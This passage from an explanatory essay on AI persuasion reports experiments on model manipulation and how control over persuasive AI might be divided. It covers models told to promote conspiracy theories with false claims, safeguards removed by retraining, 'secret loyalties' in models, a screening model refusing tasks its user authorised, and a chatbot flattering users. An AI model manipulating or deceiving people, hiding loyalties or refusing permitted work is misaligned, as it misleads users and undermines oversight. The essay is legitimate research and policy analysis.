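OpenAI signed the code, so it has agreed to assess manipulation for European regulators even though it removed persuasion from its own framework. Meta refused to sign, but it still has the legal duty and must find another way to show that it complies.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

Manipulative tactics can fail, and a model can change people's minds without using them. Developers therefore need to measure the tactics and the results separately, as Google DeepMind did in experiments with 10,101 people.

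Akbulut and colleagues measured attempts at manipulation by having a second language model check each of Gemini 3 Pro's replies about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. They checked the second model's judgments against 5,401 human annotations. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the system prompt called for manipulative tactics, and in 8.8% when it gave only a covert goal and forbade deception.

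To measure results, the researchers asked people for their views before and after the conversation, then gave them a chance to act. Participants could, for example, sign a petition, invest part of a bonus, or give up part of it to try a food supplement. The causes, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers revealed this afterwards.

The results depended on the subject. In finance, the model changed more beliefs than the control group's information cards did and persuaded more people to stake their bonus. In public policy, it changed more beliefs but did not bring in significantly more donations. In health, the model without manipulative instructions strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did, possibly because its safety training made it repetitive on medical subjects. Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24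 comparisons. Developers therefore can't assume that test results from one subject and country will hold in another.

Some tactics may backfire. Beliefs changed less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting.

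To decide whether a model is near its manipulation threshold, Google relies mainly on the measure of results, which counts every change of mind, including those based on good evidence. An honest model could therefore come close to the threshold by being convincing, while a dishonest model that persuaded poorly would easily stay below it.

Before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, Google ran a smaller version of the test with 610 people in the UK. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly more successful. The company judged that the results were far below its alert threshold, but did not state what result would trigger an alert.

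The lack of a significant difference is weak reassurance because the test was small. At most 421 people talked to each model, so the margin of error on the difference between the two could be almost seven percentage points either way. The new model could have been noticeably more persuasive without the test detecting it.

Other developers have started to assess this risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) covers harmful manipulation as a dangerous capability, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

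### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues tested safeguards in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. The model was allowed to lie in all but the third experiment. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories false.

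| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

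There was no control group, but earlier experiments of this kind found almost no change among people who discussed something else.

On average, GPT-4o was no more persuasive when it argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one. The usual safeguards made no detectable difference, because the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the model without safeguards. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose more among people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory than among those who heard the case against it. However, large changes in belief were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. In the same experiment, 16% of them moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

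When GPT-4o was also told to be accurate, it did not promote the conspiracy theory as instructed in about 15% of conversations, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did promote the theory, it was only about two-thirds as persuasive as the standard model. The accuracy instruction did not detectably weaken its arguments against conspiracy theories.

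GPT-5.2 behaved this way without the instruction. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was told to persuade.

The companies' published policies were a poor guide to these results. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, yet its model resisted best. Google had a manipulation threshold, and Anthropic warns at length against manipulation in its constitution, but Gemini complied in 88% of conversations and Claude in 97%. This was one test with one kind of instruction, and later models may do better or worse. Raising someone's belief in a conspiracy theory by 16 points is far from severe harm, so Gemini's result is consistent with Google's view that the model was below its threshold, but it also shows how much misleading persuasion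 that threshold allows.

Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, people had another conversation in which they were told that the AI had misled them and its false claims were rebutted. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. But the correction came immediately, and outside an experiment few people who have been misled will receive one.

The misled participants were also reluctant to spread what they had heard. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory cut the share of people willing to share a post supporting it by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for a theory raised that share by less than nine points with every model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may privately believe a theory but not want to risk their reputation by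 sharing it.

### What an accuracy rule can't do

A model can mislead people even when its claims are accurate. Belief in the conspiracy theories rose even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, by 5 to 12 points in the first three experiments. For example, a model could support the theory that airliners spray mind-altering chemicals by describing real cloud-seeding programmes and leaving out the evidence against spraying, without saying anything a fact-checker would correct.

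A deployer can also remove the rule, which in Costello's third experiment was only a few lines in the system prompt. Training the model to follow the rule makes it harder to remove, but anyone who can download a model can retrain it. Google acknowledges in its framework that releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, may let people strip out its safeguards. Further training can also remove safeguards from a closed model, and the first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that had lost nearly all of them this way.

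Finally, someone has to decide what counts as accurate. Some conspiracies are real, and in 1970 a model restricted to established facts would have had no grounds for saying that the CIA had drugged people without their consent. The supplier currently decides, and the public doesn't always agree. OpenAI compared people's preferences among chatbot answers with rankings based on its Model Spec, and the two matched about 80% of the time. They differed mainly on sexual material, political content and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. An owner could tilt public opinion by adjusting the standard of accuracy on a few subjects.

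### What outsiders can check

Anyone with access to a public model can test its answers, as Costello and colleagues did. Google DeepMind (2026) has released the materials needed to repeat its human studies, so a university could run the same test on a competitor's model. Such tests are expensive because they need thousands of participants, and they can't reveal the instructions a company has given the model in its own product.

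Developers also hire outsiders to test models before release. For Gemini 3 Pro, testers sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects including extremism and threats to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers. Google's report doesn't name the testers or give the rate. The testers checked for harmful text but didn't measure how the answers affected readers, so a polite, one-sided conversation about a referendum would probably have passed.

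European regulators can see much more than the public can. Companies that signed the code must send the EU's AI Office a report on the risks of each of their most capable models, and must usually let independent evaluators test these models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and access to a model, and to fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The code asks companies to publish a summary of their report only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

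Even a regulator with all these documents may not learn how a model affects people in ordinary use. The best evidence would come from the company's own product tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a chatbot. The company could add a few questions about politics to such a test and find out within weeks whether one version was shifting opinions. But it would have little reason to ask, since it might have to disclose a bad result.

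## Who should control these technologies?

No company, government or AI system should control these technologies alone, because each could gain from abusing them and hide much of what it did. Dividing the powers to build, direct, inspect and stop the technologies among different bodies is safer, but only if those bodies are independent of one another and can act in time.

Every proposal relies on somebody behaving well, so it helps to ask of each one who gains from abuse, who could detect it, who could stop it, and who could gain influence over whoever does the checking.

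### Companies under pressure from customers

Competition is the main argument for leaving companies in charge. If several suppliers offer similar chatbots, one that manipulates its users may lose them, and no single owner reaches the whole public. The legal scholar Jack Balkin adds in *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* that governments and campaigners will press platforms to remove speech they dislike, and that this pressure does less damage if there are many platforms.

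But customers may not notice the manipulation. Balkin also points out that people can't judge what their data is worth, because details that look harmless alone become revealing in combination. A platform's owner can change too. At a panel discussion in 2021, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama asked what would happen if a future Rupert Murdoch used a large platform for his own political ends (*Reconciling Social Media & Democracy*, Hendrix, 2021). Elon Musk bought Twitter a year later. Democracy Digest's *How to save democracy from technology* reports that Fukuyama and two colleagues likened such power to a loaded gun on a table, which someone with worse intentions could pick up.

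Defenders of the market can reply that the law should make it easier to leave a service. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, want users to be able to move the data an AI service holds about them to a competitor. Fukuyama doubts that this would work for social networks, because a "like" on one platform has no clear equivalent on another. He also expects that if a court broke up Facebook, one of the pieces would soon dominate again. His doubts apply less to chatbots, because users don't need their friends to be on the same one and their past conversations are mostly text that another model can read.

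### Governments as licensers and owners

A government can demand documents, order changes and protect people who never noticed that anyone was influencing them. Burtell and Woodside consider restricting powerful persuasive systems to a few governments or companies that seem responsible. But they say this would be hard because few countries can block foreign systems and many governments wouldn't accept one another as trusted users.

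Licences would also give governments leverage over domestic companies. If a minister could withdraw a chatbot's licence before an election, the company might change the chatbot's answers to please her without being asked. If the state owned the chatbot, it would also have people's conversations. Balkin is "deeply skeptical" that police and security agencies would give up access to data from a state-run social network, and people tell chatbots more than they post on social networks.

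An independent agency could issue the licences instead, and courts could overturn its decisions. That would help in countries with strong courts, but people in countries without them need the protection most.

### A duty of loyalty to users

A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or lawyer, whom the law obliges to put another person's interests first. Balkin (2015) argued that many online companies are in a similar position, because they encourage people to trust them and then use information in ways those people can't monitor. He would make them "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. They could still sell targeted advertising, but they couldn't use personal data to addict or manipulate users, whatever their privacy policies said. The proposal would also limit the state, since the police would need probable cause or a warrant to get the data.

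In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks applies fiduciary duties to some relationships between people and AI systems. The deployer would owe these duties, which would rule out kickbacks and exploiting users' emotional reliance. A companion app that made users feel guilty for leaving would probably violate them, even if nobody could prove serious harm.

The timed loan offer is harder to classify. Balkin counts influence as manipulation only if it leaves the person worse off, and the customer got the cheapest loan available. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) proposes a broader duty that would bar companies from designing tools or processing data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. A court might decide that timing an offer for a customer's most anxious evening breaches that duty.

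Khan and Pozen (2019) are the best-known critics. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, they fear that the idea would make people complacent about the platforms' size and business model. They argue in their *Symposium* post that directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'. Facebook's paying customers are advertisers, so it has little economic reason to put users first.

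Tuch (2020) replies in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that company law doesn't let directors break other laws to increase profits. If the law required loyalty to users, directors would have to comply, and financial firms already manage similar conflicts. Daniel Solove, another privacy scholar, argues on TeachPrivacy that Khan and Pozen took the idea too literally, because he had wanted to adapt concepts from fiduciary law rather than apply it directly.

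Tuch's reply seems right about directors' legal duties, but a company would still profit from unnoticed violations. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) expect private lawsuits to be too weak against disloyal AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user). Customers can't see when an agent steers them to a partner's hotel, and each loses little. The paper recommends that companies disclose commercial ties and report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission.

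Khan and Pozen's worry about the size of firms remains, because a firm can be loyal to its users and still be a monopoly. Balkin answers that a duty of loyalty can operate alongside stronger competition law.

### Ranking services that users choose

Middleware is software from an outside company that decides what a user sees on a platform. *Why Middleware Is the Only Solution to Platform Power* (Fukuyama, 2023) presents it as an alternative to relying on platforms or the state. For example, a group of universities could fund a service that shows students which websites are academically credible. Someone who distrusted the universities could choose another service, and no single owner would decide what everyone saw.

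Cost and privacy are serious problems for middleware. In *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), the Stanford legal scholar Daphne Keller asks who would pay to process and moderate so much material, and what would happen to the data of a user's friends, who may never have agreed to share their posts with the user's ranking service. Fukuyama suggests that Congress might have to make platforms share their advertising revenue with middleware companies. Privacy law could limit what those companies keep, but data could still leak from each additional company.

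Platforms can also cut off a service that depends on their data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Enabling a Thriving Middleware Market* gives the example of BlockParty, an app that let people remove trolls from their feeds on X. It stopped working there in 2023, after X changed the terms on which outside developers could get data. The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds for other users. But according to *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026), a study of those feeds, it is unclear what would motivate developers to do the work or whether their feeds could compete with a large platform's own.

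Critics also object that people would choose services that reinforced their views. Fukuyama concedes that someone would build a service that amplified everything Donald Trump said. He replies that public policy should only stop large platforms from artificially accelerating conspiracy theories or suppressing legitimate views, not try to eliminate lawful speech. His reply addresses concern about a platform owner's power well, but doesn't resolve concern about polarisation.

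Middleware suits feeds better than chatbots. An outside service can reorder existing posts, but a chatbot's supplier writes the answer itself.

### An AI that screens influence for its user

People could use a personal AI system to check what other systems tell them, and unlike a person, it would not get tired of checking. Burtell and Woodside suggest that such a system could warn its user about deceptive language from another AI. In the loan example, it could compare the false deadline with the lender's published rates, or notice that offers arrived only on evenings when the customer had been spending anxiously.

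But to recognise the evenings when she is anxious, the screening system would need her spending records, which its supplier could use to exploit the same weakness. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of Amazon's shopping agent, whose users aren't told how it weighs Amazon's products against alternatives. Bias in a screening system could be even harder to detect, because the user wouldn't see what the system had removed.

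Screening systems can also be too cautious. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, an early test with 47 scenarios, found that a model sometimes declined tasks its user had authorised. A duty of loyalty would make screening systems more trustworthy, and an open model running on the user's own computer could keep her records private. People who can't afford or operate such a system would still lack its protection.

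### Publicly funded models

Sanders and Schneier mention that the governments of Switzerland, Singapore and Indonesia are building public alternatives to commercial AI. A public model doesn't need to sell advertisements or keep people talking. Switzerland's Apertus is also open, so anyone with suitable computers can run it without sending conversations to the government.

A government could still choose the public model's managers, or cut its budget after an unwelcome answer. A long-term budget and an independent board would make this harder. If the developers publish the training data and each version of the model, outsiders can also check for politically motivated changes. Few people may use a public model if commercial ones are better, and it would then do little to limit the influence of commercial developers.

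### Banning some uses

In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, written for the AI safety organisation Future of Life Institute, Van Beek (2025) proposes banning models capable of "superhuman persuasion and manipulation". If the capability itself is the danger, a ban would prevent anyone, including the government, from abusing it.

It isn't clear which models a ban on superhuman persuasive capability would make illegal. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest between AI and human debaters, whether the AI was superhuman depended partly on how much it could write and how fast. The ban would also cover models unusually good at talking people out of conspiracy theories.

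Burtell and Woodside warn that a general ban on AI persuasion would have many loopholes, because almost anything can persuade. Their example is the Thai government, which supports restaurants abroad in the hope of improving foreigners' opinion of Thailand. Thieves could also copy a stolen model endlessly, which they can't do with uranium.

Some existing laws ban particular practices instead, which is more workable because an inspector doesn't have to decide whether a model is superhuman. But the government would still choose whom to investigate.

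### AI that refuses everyone

Developers could train models to refuse manipulative orders, even from a government or the developer itself. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that anyone who wants to stage a coup today needs many people to cooperate, and that AI could remove that limit. Propaganda campaigns also need many people to cooperate, and AI could remove that limit too. A model that refused to write propaganda would restore part of the protection that staff provide now when they refuse.

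One objection is that whoever writes the model's values would then be in control. A developer could define its opponents' arguments as manipulation and its own as education. Hadshar also worries that a company's chief executive could give models "secret loyalties" that nobody else knows about.

Supporters can reply that refusing an order gives a developer less power than issuing one, especially if its rules are narrow and public and people can use other models. But a model that refuses only one party's requests still tilts an election, and a government could retrain an open model to obey. Refusal is a useful extra obstacle, but it doesn't settle who should be in charge.

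### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Who gains from abuse | Who could detect it | Who could stop it | Who could capture the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies under market pressure | Owners and advertisers | Mostly the company | The company, or customers who leave | The company, by controlling access to evidence |
| State licensing or ownership | The governing party | Officials, and journalists if they have access | The state or the courts | The governing party |
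| Duty of loyalty | The company and its partners | Regulators and claimants who obtain documents | Courts and regulators | Companies, by lobbying for weak rules |
| Middleware | The ranking service and its backers | Users and researchers, if the ranking rules are public | Users, by switching | The platform, by controlling data and payment |
| Personal screening AI | Its supplier | Testers, and users who compare systems | The user | Its supplier |
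| Publicly funded model | The governing party | Anyone who can test an open model | Its managers or funders | The government, through money and appointments |
| Ban on some uses | Violators and anyone exempt | Investigators and whistleblowers | Regulators and courts | The government, by enforcing selectively |
| AI that refuses | Whoever writes its values | The developer, and outside testers in part | The developer | The developer |

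In most rows of the table, whoever gains from abuse can also influence the checker. A duty of loyalty is less vulnerable to this problem because courts and claimants are separate from the company, but they have trouble detecting violations. Middleware makes it easier to stop using a biased service, although many people would probably never change the default.

### A chatbot tilts a month before a vote

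Suppose a country has 20 million voters, and half of them use the same chatbot. Thirty days before an election, an update makes its answers slightly more favourable to one of the two parties. If one user in 100 switches to that party from the other, the gap between the parties changes by 200,000 votes, or one percentage point. The one-in-100 rate is an assumption, close to Kalla's uncertain estimate for covert persuasion.

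If only the company can act, the result depends on whether it looks for the tilt and wants to remove it. A slight tilt would be harder to notice than the ChatGPT update that flattered users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point effect on voting intentions, the company would need answers from about 39,000 users of each version. With ten million users, it could collect them quickly, but it might decide not to ask, particularly if its owner liked the favoured party.

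A state regulator could order the company to investigate, but it might wait until after the vote if the tilt helped the governing party. It would have a reason to act at once if the tilt helped the opposition, and it might claim to see such a tilt where there was none.

A remedy for breaching a duty of loyalty would probably come too late, since a lawsuit can easily last longer than a month. The claim would also be hard to win, because Balkin's proposal mostly leaves companies free to decide how they organise public discussion, and a voter who switched parties may not be worse off.

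Screening systems would directly protect only the people who used them. If one in ten of the chatbot's users had a screening system that worked perfectly, the chatbot would change the gap by 180,000 votes instead of 200,000. But those systems could also compare the chatbot's answers with other models' and report any differences, which might alert everyone else.

### The state as both check and suspect

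The election case shows why neither companies nor the state can safely be the other's only supervisor. Only a state can force a powerful company to open its files or change its product. But the people who run the state want to win elections, and a regulator with that power may help them control the company. A weak regulator would leave the company in control.

A company and a government can also help each other. Nathalie Maréchal, a digital rights researcher on Fukuyama's panel, said platforms' wish to please governments affects their decisions about content. Fukuyama said Facebook had removed criticism of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. More recently, according to the magazine Persuasion, Meta and X settled lawsuits over their removal of Trump, although observers had widely expected the companies to win. The settlements suggest that a large company may prefer pleasing a government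 to opposing it, though they don't prove that either company changed what users see.

Moving control from companies to the state, or back again, therefore isn't enough. A check on a company also has to work when the government likes what the company is doing.

### Dividing the four powers

In a divided system, several companies would build the models. The companies and their deployers would direct the models, but would have to record every change to a model or its instructions. Independent auditors and university researchers would inspect the models, and a court could order a company to stop. Anyone, including a political party, could complain to the auditors and appeal to the court if the auditors did nothing.

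In the election case, the auditors would have tested the chatbot before the campaign. Suppose they had compared 2,000 pairs of answers about the two parties and found that each party received the warmer answer half the time. If the favoured party received the warmer answer 55% of the time after the update, the auditors would have nearly a 90% chance of detecting the change with another 2,000 comparisons, which they could finish within days.

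The chatbot might have changed because of the news, for example if one party's leader had just resigned over a bribe. The auditors could check whether other chatbots had changed in the same way and ask for the company's records. If only this chatbot had changed, and the change began with the update, the update would be the likely cause.

A court could then order the company to restore the earlier version until after the vote. It would only have to decide whether the update had caused an unexplained change, not what balanced answers look like. This isn't perfectly neutral, because the update might have corrected a bias in the earlier version. In the United States, the order might also violate the company's right to free speech. But it would give officials much less power than letting them write the answers. If the order came three weeks before the vote, much of the tilt's effect might fade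 before people voted.

Researchers need access to the company's data as well as its public chatbot, because testing the chatbot's answers can't show how often voters ask it about politics. The right to complain matters because auditors may overlook a subject or prefer not to investigate a powerful company. Neither safeguard works if the company chooses the researchers or a minister can dismiss the auditors.

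Countries could also divide up the development of advanced AI. Hadshar and the philosopher Will MacAskill are wary of putting all of it in one international institution. They prefer an international body that hires several competing developers, so that no single developer builds everything.

### When division fails

Separate bodies don't help much if one person or party controls them all. If a government appoints the auditors, funds the researchers and chooses the judges, every check will fail at once. A company could gain similar influence without appointing anyone if the auditors, journalists and courts all used its AI to analyse the evidence. Hadshar wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists, not only the executive, to have access to the best AI systems. That would help most if those systems came from more than one supplier.

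Divided control can also be too slow. If a tilt began two days before the vote, the election would probably be over before a court had heard the evidence. Hadshar worries more broadly that checks and balances, which developed over centuries for people working at human speed, may not keep up with large numbers of AI systems. She says she would expect only moderate concentration of power if AI stopped improving now.

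If auditors find that a chatbot is slanting its answers to sway an election, they could publish their evidence at once, while only a court could order a change. Some voters would miss or ignore the warning, so the chatbot might still sway the result. For an ordinary election, that seems a smaller risk than letting a single official suspend the chatbot immediately and having a court review the decision later. Two days before the vote, a false accusation could take away a chatbot that half the voters use, and the court couldn't rerun the campaign. Waiting for a court would be much harder to defend if an AI system were attacking hospitals.
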